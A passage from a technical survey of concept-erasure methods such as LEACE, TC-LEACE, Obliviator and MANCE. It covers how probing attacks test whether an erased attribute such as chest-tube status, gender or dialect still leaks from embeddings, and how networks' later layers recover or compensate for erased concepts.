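1. Compute the imputation ceiling from the labels.
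2. Train several kinds of attacker: logistic regression, neural networks, and at least one nonlinear method of a different kind, such as nearest neighbours or an SVM with a radial kernel, which classifies a vector by its similarity to training examples. Tune each one on validation people, and restart the networks from several random starting points.
3. Train each attacker once without the task label and once with it as an extra input. For linear attackers, also train a separate one for each value of the label.
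4. Score the attackers that know the task label by comparing only people who share the same label. Report each task group separately as well as the average.
5. Shuffle the concept labels within each task group of the attacker's training data, retrain and score again. Many such runs show how far above 0.5 an attacker can land by luck.
6. Repeat the attacks on the original vectors.

Trying different kinds of attacker is important because a failed attack may only mean that training went badly. When Akbari and colleagues tested one eraser, their neural networks performed at chance, but an SVM with a radial kernel was about 80% accurate. After they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, these did about as well as the SVM. The information had survived erasure, and an audit that used only neural networks would have missed it.

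### An audit of chest X-rays

He and colleagues audited embeddings of CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts had marked tubes and pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% also show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the other images. β is therefore 0.77, and the ceiling is 0.886.

The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs, and had 768 dimensions. The attackers were logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. Apart from deciding when to stop training the network, He and colleagues did not tune them, so a determined attacker might do better than these AUROCs for tube status:

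| Test | Original vectors | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained and tested on the eraser's fitting data | – | 0.500 | – |
| Attack without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Diagnosis alone (imputation ceiling) | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Attack with the diagnosis, scored within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

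Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker reaches an AUROC of 0.771 on the LEACE embeddings. He and colleagues also shuffled the tube labels, and only about one shuffled run in 40 would be expected to exceed 0.578. An evaluator who ran only the first three tests would probably approve the embeddings for release, because the linear probe is at chance and the attack without the diagnosis does worse than the diagnosis alone.

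The attack without the diagnosis misses this leak because AUROC mostly compares images with different diagnoses. In a typical test set, only about 20% of the pairs consist of two images with the same diagnosis, so an attacker can separate patients well within each diagnosis and still have a low overall score.

The 0.771 figure depends on very few images. Each test set has only 34 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax, and comparisons involving them make up slightly more than half of the within-diagnosis score.

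The attackers' validation data had between one and nine such images, too few to choose between attackers by their within-diagnosis score. He et al. therefore chose by the overall score, which sometimes selected the weaker attacker. On embeddings from two other networks, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, the selected attackers had within-diagnosis AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 after LEACE, while the neural-network attacker alone had 0.723 and 0.731. If one of the groups is this small, an evaluator should report every attacker's score, not just the selected one's.

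### Why LEACE made diagnosis harder

LEACE left most of the tube information available to a neural network but removed much of what a linear classifier needs for the authorised task, detecting pneumothorax. The linear classifier's AUROC on that task fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while the AUROC of a neural network trained for the same task fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

The linear loss arises because linear guardedness in the whole population conflicts with linear guardedness within each diagnosis. Suppose that a linear score is on average 1 point higher for patients with pneumothorax than for patients without it, in both tube groups. If tubes made no other difference to the score, patients with tubes would average 0.77 points higher than the rest because more of them have pneumothorax. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so within each diagnosis, patients with tubes must score 0.77 points lower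 on average than patients without.

After this shift, a patient with both pneumothorax and a tube scores only 0.23 points higher than a patient with neither, so a linear classifier can hardly distinguish them. The shift is also evidence of a tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis.

The measurements fit this explanation. The linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing images showing both pneumothorax and a tube from images showing neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For images showing pneumothorax but no tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Comparisons between images that differ in tube status accounted for 73% of the total drop.

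A custodian can estimate this cost before erasing anything. Suppose the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, and the classifier's AUROC is A within each tube group. After LEACE, the AUROC for comparing patients who have both pneumothorax and a tube with patients who have neither should be

Φ[(1 − β) × Φ⁻¹(A)]

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With A = 0.886 and β = 0.77 this gives 0.61. He and colleagues used a fuller version that lets A differ between the groups. It predicted that comparisons across tube groups would contribute 0.146 to the overall loss in AUROC, and the measured figure was 0.128. The prediction was somewhat too high because LEACE did not fully equalise the means on new patients.

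### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues' task-conditional eraser, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences between tube groups that exist among patients with the same diagnosis. To see how this differs from LEACE, let c₁ be the covariance between the embedding and tube status among patients with pneumothorax, and c₀ the same covariance among the rest. Let q be the share of patients with pneumothorax. The overall covariance, which LEACE sets to zero, has three parts:

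Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean embeddings of patients with and without pneumothorax, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of each group who had tubes. The third part lies along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the diagnoses, which a linear classifier needs for its task. LEACE deletes the direction of the whole sum. TC-LEACE uses the same formula, but its projection P covers the rescaled directions of c₀ and c₁ and leaves the third part alone. The custodian needs both labels to fit the eraser, but can apply it without them.

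With TC-LEACE, the linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.865, so the loss was about a quarter of the loss with LEACE. The within-diagnosis attack scored 0.767, almost the same as before. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost utility for linear recipients, but it did not make the tubes harder for a nonlinear attacker to detect.

The attack without the diagnosis did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.857 against 0.804). He and colleagues don't count this as extra leakage, because the recipients are authorised to infer the diagnosis, and the diagnosis helps predict a tube. A custodian who also worries about outsiders with no right to the diagnosis might reasonably disagree, because those outsiders can guess better about tubes after TC-LEACE.

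Even the linear guarantee within each diagnosis was only approximate on new patients. To estimate c₀ in 768 dimensions, the eraser had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore also tested both erasers after fitting them on the embeddings to be released, which a custodian can do if it knows every patient's tube status. The table gives the within-diagnosis AUROCs.

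| Attacker | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, patients without pneumothorax | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| Logistic regression, patients with pneumothorax | 0.530 | 0.483 |
| Neural network, both groups | 0.740 | 0.655 |

Here TC-LEACE stopped the linear attacker, and LEACE did not, although its global guarantee held exactly on these vectors. Neither stopped the neural network.

Post-hoc orthogonalization, an older defence, made the leak worse: the neural network's within-diagnosis AUROC rose from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944. The method subtracts the overall difference between the group means from the vector of every patient who had a tube. That difference includes a large component due to pneumothorax, so subtracting it moves patients with tubes away from other patients with the same diagnosis. An eraser that uses each person's true concept value can therefore add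 information about that value to the vectors.

### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

A single hospital dataset provides only one value of β, so He and colleagues varied it using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They tested 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept, with |β| between 0 and 0.68. The embeddings came from four general-purpose image networks.

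After LEACE, the linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair. On new people, attackers without the task label averaged 0.538 to 0.554 with linear models and 0.863 to 0.903 with neural networks, depending on the network that produced the embeddings. Attackers who knew the task label did about as well within task groups, keeping 91% to 97% of the advantage over chance that they had on the original vectors. So for most of these attributes, LEACE offered almost no protection against an attacker who could train a small neural network.

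TC-LEACE helped only when the task and the concept were strongly associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the linear loss that came from comparisons across concept groups. In the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for multiple testing. A custodian should therefore calculate β before choosing between the two erasers.

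### Obliviator and the measurement of nonlinear dependence

LEACE and TC-LEACE only set covariances to zero. Several newer erasers are meant to remove nonlinear relationships too.

Akbari and colleagues built Obliviator around a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It applies smooth nonlinear functions to the vector and to the concept, and adds up the squared covariances between the results. If the family of functions is rich enough, HSIC is zero only when the vector and the concept are statistically independent. On n examples, one can estimate it as

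HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²

where K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity of every pair of concept labels, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when people with the same concept value tend to have more similar vectors than people with different values.

Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains a small neural network to turn each vector into a new one that has low HSIC with the concept but high HSIC with the original vector, and with the task label if one is available. It then finds nonlinear features of the new vector that have no covariance with the concept and as much covariance as possible with the information worth keeping. These features are the input to the next round. When Akbari and colleagues tried to erase the concept in one round, it remained detectable.

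They attacked the result with three training runs of a neural network and seven versions of an SVM with a radial kernel, and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. After enough rounds, that accuracy fell close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, for both gender in biographies and dialect in tweets.

The loss in task accuracy depended heavily on how the task was associated with the erased concept. One experiment erased dialect from tweet vectors, without using the sentiment labels, until the attackers could identify the dialect only 55% of the time. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

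### Matching densities and staying near natural vectors

Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* takes a simpler approach. It learns an orthogonal projection, which deletes some directions and leaves the rest unchanged, and chooses the directions so that the distributions of the concept groups match as closely as possible afterwards. The user decides how many directions to keep. Because a projection can't reshape what it keeps, it has to delete every direction in which the groups differ, even if it also carries useful information. Simai and colleagues compared their own eraser with this method and others on BERT's vectors for biographies. All of the other methods except Obliviator either left considerably more gender information or lost substantially more accuracy at predicting professions.

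Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tried to limit this kind of damage. They assume that the vectors a network produces for natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that an edit which follows this surface will disturb less of the other information. Their eraser repeats four steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept. To save time, MANCE retrains it only every eighth round.
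2. For each vector, compute the direction in which a small change would most affect the network's prediction.
3. Find the nearest unedited vectors, work out the main directions in which they vary, and keep only the part of the change that lies in those directions.
4. Remove some of the vector's component along the remaining direction, moving it by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

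The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then deletes two further directions in which the groups have different variances. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), for 39 settings in all, and limited how far erasure could reduce accuracy on a second attribute. With a limit of 3 percentage points, a newly trained probe was on average within 0.1 points of majority-class accuracy in the 37 settings where MANCE++ stayed inside the limit. After LEACE alone, the average gap was 19 points. For gender, where the second attribute was profession, MANCE++ brought the probe down to chance for only 3 of the 13 models with a 1-point limit, but for 12 with a 5-point limit.

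These results are weaker evidence about a real attacker than they look. The attacker was a single kind of small neural network, similar to the ones MANCE trains to decide what to remove, and the main comparison included no SVM. Avitan and colleagues also measured leakage on the test data after every round and reported the round where it was closest to chance. With 2,400 test examples, random variation moves each measurement by about 1 point, so picking the best of many rounds makes the leakage look smaller than it is. Their comparison with Obliviator is also hard to interpret, because in one table Obliviator stays within the 1-point limit in 13 of the 39 settings, while another table implies that it did so in all 39.

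### A decoder that is told the concept

Simai and colleagues found a different way to preserve information. An encoder network turns each vector x into a code r(x) of 512 numbers. A decoder network then tries to rebuild x from the code together with the person's true concept value. Training minimises

average squared error of the rebuilt vector + λ × HSIC(code, concept)

where λ sets the balance between the two goals. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, but it does need to contain everything else. The custodian would release the codes and keep the decoder.

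Their attackers were neural networks with five hidden layers, and each attacker's accuracy is the highest from three training runs. The table compares their eraser with Obliviator on the biographies, at roughly equal gender accuracy. Always guessing the majority gender is right 53.7% of the time.

| Vectors from | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy: original vectors | Encoder-decoder | Obliviator |
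|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 81% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | – | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 85% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama | about 63% | 83% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

The higher figures for Obliviator generally come from versions that used the profession labels during erasure, whereas the encoder-decoder never used them. Simai and colleagues trained five erasers for each method from different random starting points and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a custodian who trains only one will probably get somewhat worse results.

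They also tried other attackers. On tweets where the task was to predict whether the author mentioned another user, a neural network identified the dialect 52.9% of the time, an SVM 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest of the three methods, 57.3%. Chance was 50.1%.

Another test showed that the codes were not independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on held-out tweets and compared it with its values after shuffling the dialect labels. They repeated this on 20 separate samples, using a threshold that an independent code would exceed in about one sample in 20.

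| Tweets per sample | Samples that showed dependence: mention task | Sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With the original BERT vectors, all 20 samples showed dependence even at 1,000 tweets. The eraser had therefore removed most, but not all, of the dependence. The number of labelled examples belongs in the threat model because someone with 1,000 labelled tweets might find nothing in a file that someone with 5,000 could exploit.

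An attacker who knows the eraser may also be able to undo it. Simai and colleagues tested this on a language model's vectors for toxic and non-toxic prompts. They compared their own method with MiMiC, which gives the toxic vectors the same mean and covariance as the non-toxic ones. A new probe detected toxicity in MiMiC's edited vectors 71.3% of the time. After the researchers inverted the edit, that rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for the untouched vectors. If an attacker can invert an edit, the edit has only made the concept harder to find. Their own method compresses each vector into a shorter code and has no exact inverse, so this attack didn't apply to it, but probes still detected toxicity 77.1% of the time.

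### What perfect erasure would cost

Suppose that someone builds an eraser that works perfectly, so that the erased vector r(x) is statistically independent of the concept Z. Simai and colleagues prove that, for vectors with discrete values and an eraser that adds no randomness,

I(x; r(x)) = H(x | Z) − H(x | r(x), Z)

where I is Shannon's mutual information, H(x | Z) is the uncertainty about the original vector for someone who knows the concept, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains if they also have the erased vector. The last term can't be negative, so the erased vector can retain at most H(x | Z). For example, if a vector contains 10 bits of information and completely reveals a one-bit concept, perfect erasure can keep at most 9 bits. The eraser reaches this limit when someone could rebuild the original exactly from the erased vector and the concept, which is what the decoder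 is trained to do.

Simai and colleagues show that an eraser that reaches the limit keeps all the other information in the vector, assuming that this information is independent of the concept. That assumption fails in the hospital example, where the other information includes the diagnosis. In a simulation, they gradually strengthened the association between the concept and one of three underlying variables. Their eraser kept prediction of the concept at chance and preserved the two unrelated variables, but it lost more of the third as the association grew.

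For the chest X-rays, any classifier that used only the erased embedding would have to flag the same share of patients with and without tubes. A classifier that was right about every patient without a tube would flag 11% of them, the share who have pneumothorax. It would then flag only 11% of the patients with tubes, although 88% of them have pneumothorax, so it would miss at least seven in eight of the pneumothorax cases in that group.

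Tube status wouldn't be private either. This classifier flags every patient who has pneumothorax but no tube. If an attacker knows that a patient has pneumothorax and the classifier doesn't flag them, the patient must have had a tube. The attacker can't learn anything about tubes from the embedding alone, but can combine it with the diagnosis to identify most of the patients who had both.

He and colleagues use the same reasoning as for group means to prove that some leak of this kind is unavoidable. If a useful flag did not depend on tubes within any diagnosis, it would still be more common among patients with tubes, because more of them have pneumothorax. Independence requires the flag to be equally common with and without tubes, so any useful flag must depend on tubes within at least one diagnosis.

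This applies to all four nonlinear erasers, because they aim for independence over the whole population. The closer they come to independence while remaining useful for an associated task, the less they can protect the concept from someone who knows the task label. He and colleagues leave building a nonlinear eraser that works within task groups as an open problem.

Such an eraser would still protect only the attributes the custodian had thought of. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) examined the more ambitious goal of a representation that lets recipients infer the task label but nothing about a person beyond what that label implies. They proved that limiting leakage to this level for every attribute conflicts with high utility.

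To see why, suppose that in the extreme case the embedding revealed nothing about the X-ray among patients with the same diagnosis. A fixed eraser would have to give one vector to all patients with pneumothorax and one vector to all patients without it. But some X-rays are ambiguous, so a patient with pneumothorax and a patient without it could have identical images. The eraser uses only the image, so it would give both patients the same vector. Every patient would then have that vector, and the embedding would be useless.

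A custodian can therefore test whether a release reveals chest tubes, or any other attribute it has labels for, but it can't promise that a useful embedding reveals only the diagnosis. For custodians who need to guard against nonlinear attackers but lack a suitable nonlinear eraser, He and colleagues recommend also restricting access to the file and requiring recipients to sign data-use agreements.

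## When the network's own later layers are the reader

To find out whether a network relies on a concept, researchers can place an eraser between two of its layers and run the later layers on the edited vectors. Those later layers, with their existing weights, are the reader, so researchers don't train an attacker. They test whether the later layers can still use the concept.

### Two ways to get the concept back

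Later layers can sometimes decode the concept from the erased vector. A linear eraser leaves nonlinear traces of the concept, and the nonlinear steps in later layers might make these traces readable again, as the two ReLU units did in the coin example.

Later layers can also copy the concept from somewhere the eraser did not edit, such as the vector for "she" when the eraser edited only "nurse". The concept can also get through the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. If an eraser edits only what enters the layer's own computation, the unedited vector still reaches the next layer through this connection.

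Erasing at every position makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out. Researchers usually fit an eraser for part of speech on each word's own tag. In "the dog", this eraser removes the information that "the" is a determiner from that word's vector, but the vector may still indicate that a noun is likely to follow. A later layer could use this to infer that "dog" is a noun.

If a concept reappears after erasure, the evaluator needs to know how the later layers recovered it, because that determines the remedy. A nonlinear eraser might stop them from decoding the concept at the position it edits, but it can't stop them from copying the concept from unedited positions.

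### Why a probe at the erased layer is not enough

A linear probe that performs at chance can make an erasure look more effective than it is, because the later layers may still be able to decode the concept. A nonlinear probe can lead to the opposite error, because it is trained on labelled examples to recover the concept, whereas the later layers compute fixed functions that may not recover it.

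Fel and colleagues produced an extreme case by training a small network with an eraser in the middle. With a nonlinear block above the eraser, the network still used the concept and reached about 80% accuracy on its task. Without that block, a nonlinear probe could still explain 93% of the variance in the concept, but the remaining linear head couldn't use the concept, and accuracy fell to 50%.

Probes are also poor at measuring how much information a network can copy from one token to another. A probe that reads only the representation at "nurse" can't detect the gender information available at "she". Even if another probe finds gender at "she", that doesn't show that any later layer copies it to a position where it would affect the output.

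Correlated features can also lead a probe to find more leftover information than the network uses. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which 30% of verbs are "walk", always plural, and 70% are "goes", always singular. Suppose a model's vectors have one coordinate for number and another for the choice of verb. Deleting the number coordinate removes exactly what the model uses to choose between "walk" and "walks". But the verb coordinate still reveals whether the verb is singular or plural. A probe would therefore still find all 0.88 bits of information about number, and removing them would require deleting the verb coordinate too.

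To avoid this problem, Guerner and colleagues use the model's own predictions instead of a probe. They combine the number part of one vector with the rest of another, independently chosen vector, and measure how well the rest predicts whether the model's next word is singular or plural. In the imaginary language, the model would now choose "walk" or "walks" according to the number part, so the choice of verb would no longer predict number. By this measure, deleting a single dimension with LEACE removed most of the information about verb number from the vectors of English language models. The method only works for concepts that show in the model's choice of words.

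### How to run the test

1. Fit the eraser on the vectors at layer i. Apply it at every token position, including the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, unless the experiment is about one position.
2. Run the later layers on held-out text, once with the eraser and once without it.
3. Train new linear and nonlinear probes for the concept at layer i and at every later layer, for both runs.
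4. Measure how much the network's behaviour changes, for example its accuracy at predicting words.
5. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions in place of the eraser's.
6. Add the true value of the concept to the erased vectors as an extra input, and retrain the layers that read them. If performance doesn't recover, the eraser probably removed other useful information too.

Elazar and colleagues call the last step a selectivity control. The evaluator should interpret the later probes and the change in behaviour together:

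| Can probes at later layers read the concept? | Does behaviour change more than with random directions? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The later layers relied on the concept, or on something the eraser removed with it |
| No | No | The later layers don't need the concept for this task |
| Yes | No | The later layers may have recovered the concept, so the test can't show whether they rely on it |
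| Yes | Yes | The later layers recovered only part of the concept, or recovered it too late to use it fully |

To test whether copying is necessary, the evaluator can repeat the run with each position after layer i attending only to itself. If later probes can still recover the concept, the later layers can decode it without copying it from other positions. Blocking attention is itself a drastic change, so this run also needs a comparison with attention blocked but no eraser.

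*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, uses a gentler method. It makes selected attention heads attend equally to the current and earlier positions. These heads can no longer pick out the relevant word, but the average still includes it, so in an erasure test this method would weaken copying without preventing it.

### Part-of-speech erasure in BERT

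Elazar and colleagues ran most of these steps on BERT in 2020, using INLP as the eraser. They began with the final layer's vectors, where the only reader is the part of the network that turns a vector into a predicted word. BERT was given the whole text, including the word it had to predict, and was right 94.1% of the time. After they erased coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, accuracy fell to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after they deleted the same number of random directions.

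Erasing information about where phrases start and end barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, even though a probe could predict these boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important a property was for predicting words.

They then applied INLP at earlier layers, let the rest of the network run, and trained a new probe at each later layer. When they erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven of BERT's 12 layers, the later probes were only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points less accurate than probes on an unedited run. When they erased it from a higher layer, the probes were 16.57 to 46.39 points less accurate. So the later layers, with their weights unchanged, restored much of what INLP had removed from the early ones.

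The experiment doesn't show how the later layers restored the part of speech. The erased vector probably still indicated which word it stood for, and a later layer could have worked out the part of speech from that. The researchers also left BERT's special tokens unedited, so attention could have copied information from them. The contrast between early and late erasure doesn't necessarily mean that the early layers store the concept differently, because an erasure at layer 2 leaves ten layers to recover the concept, while one at layer 11 leaves only one.

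When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, so BERT had to guess it from context, the pattern reversed, and part of speech was harder to recover after erasure in the lower layers. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers were 32.7% to 42.1% accurate, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag. This may be because a masked position has no word of its own from which to work out the tag. The researchers left the explanation open, and they warn against comparing the two settings directly because INLP removed different numbers of dimensions in each.

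### How the eraser changes the conclusion

INLP deletes so many directions that it can damage a network whether or not the network uses the concept. To erase grammatical relations such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's final vectors. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the final-layer experiment with three erasers. INLP deleted between 240 and 779 directions, and the other two deleted between 12 and 45. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each erasure, with the accuracy after the same number of random deletions in brackets. Accuracy without any erasure was 94.1%.

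| Erased property | INLP (random) | Mean projection (random) | LEACE (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more harm than INLP did, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. With the other two erasers, random deletions did almost no harm, and deleting the property always did more harm.

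The selectivity control supported the same conclusion. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87.1% after INLP and to 96.6–96.8% after mean projection or LEACE. These figures can exceed 94.1% because the control also retrains the output layer and gives it the correct labels. They should therefore be compared with an unerased network given the same retraining and labels. Elazar and colleagues found that such a network scores 3 to 4 points above the original.

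The size of the effect is still uncertain. Mean projection and LEACE delete the same directions but replace them with different values. Erasing grammatical relations lowers performance by about 15 points with one and 7 with the other, and BERT's reliance on grammar can't explain that difference. A report should therefore name the eraser alongside the effect size.

The choice of eraser can also affect which layer appears to matter most. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. INLP's effect on word prediction was largest at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, did little harm to word prediction before layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at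 layer 11 when the word was visible, but they measured it relative to random deletions.

### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can recover a concept after a single erasure, it can be erased again at each layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. INLP is unsuitable for this because its damage accumulates over many layers until the output becomes gibberish, but LEACE changes each vector much less.

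The erasers have to be fitted in order. Editing one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, so an eraser fitted on the original network may miss part of the concept. The procedure is:

1. Run the fitting texts up to the input of the first layer and fit LEACE there.
2. Apply that eraser and run the first layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new eraser on the vectors that come out, apply it, and run the next layer.
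4. Continue to the last layer.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured how well each then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and the same number to test them. They also tried the orthogonal eraser SAL. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

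| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
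| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how heavily. The LEACE figures probably overestimate it too. After LEACE erased part of speech, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information can't by itself make predictions that bad. More likely, the layers, whose weights were fixed, received vectors unlike any in their training, and their errors grew from layer to layer.

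The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of directions but not the size of the change. In LLaMA 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, 17 random directions contain an average of 0.4% of the variance. The directions that encode part of speech could contain far more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a stricter control when it erased three concepts from each of BERT's layers with LEACE. Its random erasures matched LEACE's in energy, which measures how much an edit changes the vectors.

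The same study also tested whether each erasure harmed the behaviour it should and left other behaviour alone, and 8 of 11 checks passed. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a sentence-inference task from 59% to 45.7%, as expected. But erasing it at the deeper layers slightly improved performance on that task on average. An average over layers can therefore hide an effect that results for individual layers would show.

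Even scrubbing every layer doesn't fully prevent the network from using the concept. Belrose and colleagues applied each eraser after the normalisation step at the start of a block, so the residual connection still carried the unedited vector past the block. A block can also decode the concept from nonlinear traces and use it before the next eraser removes it. Belrose and colleagues wanted tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech, to check whether scrubbing changes behaviour as expected.

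### How a ReLU layer makes an erased concept linear again

A November 2026 result from Fel and colleagues shows decoding in more detail. They trained the image network DINOv2 to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photographs, every landbird had a land background and every waterbird had a water one. They wanted the network to ignore the background, so they applied LEACE at layer 9 to remove information about it. They measured how well different probes could read the background in test images, where each bird appeared on both backgrounds.

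| Probe at layer 9 | AUROC for the background |
|---|---|
| Original direction, found before training | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

Both linear probes could predict the background again within two layers. An evaluator who ran only linear probes at layer 9 would have concluded that LEACE had removed almost all of the background information.

LEACE had equalised the average vectors for land and water, but the covariances still differed. Suppose two coordinates, u and v, each have mean 0 and variance 1 on both backgrounds, but their correlation is 0.8 over land and −0.8 over water. The group means are equal, so a linear probe trained with logistic loss is at chance, but the product uv is usually positive over land and negative over water.

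A ReLU layer can't multiply exactly, but four units can compute something similar. As in the coin example, two of them give |u + v|. The other two give |u − v|. The difference

m = ½(|u + v| − |u − v|)

always has the same sign as uv, and its size is the smaller of |u| and |v|. If u and v are normally distributed, m averages about +0.5 over land and −0.5 over water. Because m is a weighted sum of the four units' outputs, a linear probe on the next layer can compute it. Guessing "land" whenever m is positive is right about 80% of the time. With hundreds of coordinates, many such pairs can contribute evidence. In DINOv2, a nonlinear probe limited to the two main directions of variation reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with more than 0.98 for one that used the whole vector.

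An ordinary ReLU layer can also create such traces before the eraser. Suppose that one of its units adds a task feature a to the concept b. Its output is

ReLU(a + b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a + b|

LEACE removes the part that varies linearly with b. If a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, |a + b| has no covariance with b, so LEACE leaves it in place. This value is large when a and b have the same sign, so a later layer that also receives a can recover the sign of b. Fel and colleagues recovered nearly all of the concept in their small network with a nonlinear probe after the first erasure, before any further training.

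Networks with frozen weights may therefore also contain these traces, but that doesn't mean their later layers can read them. All of DINOv2's weights could change while LEACE was in place, so the later layers could have learned to decode the background and the earlier ones to encode it nonlinearly. The result is not evidence about what frozen layers do, which is a separate question from how networks re-encode a concept during continued training. The probe scores also can't rule out that attention copied background information back from the separate vectors DINOv2 computes for each patch of the image.

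EleutherAI makes a similar distinction between frozen and trainable layers for the version of LEACE that uses each example's true label. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on this version's output often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI suspects that this version is most useful inside a frozen network, which can't adapt to the traces the eraser leaves.

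### When later layers compensate

Even if the later layers can't recover the concept, they may reduce the effect of removing it. Researchers have often observed such compensation, called self-repair, after deleting part of a network. For example, when they deleted certain attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small, other heads appeared to take over the deleted heads' function.

Some recent studies treat self-repair as real reorganisation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deletes the main components behind a behaviour, then looks for components that had seemed unimportant but now affect the output. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skips single layers in networks that make predictions from tabular data. Performance often dropped right after the skipped layer and recovered in later layers, but in one network, TabPFN(2.5), it typically didn't recover after an early layer was skipped.

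Other work suggests that part of this compensation is always active. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, even when nobody has edited the network. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more strongly when they doubled it, and added some of it back when they removed it. They caution that such extreme edits put a network in states that never occur in normal use, and that the partial restoration after removal may have a different cause.

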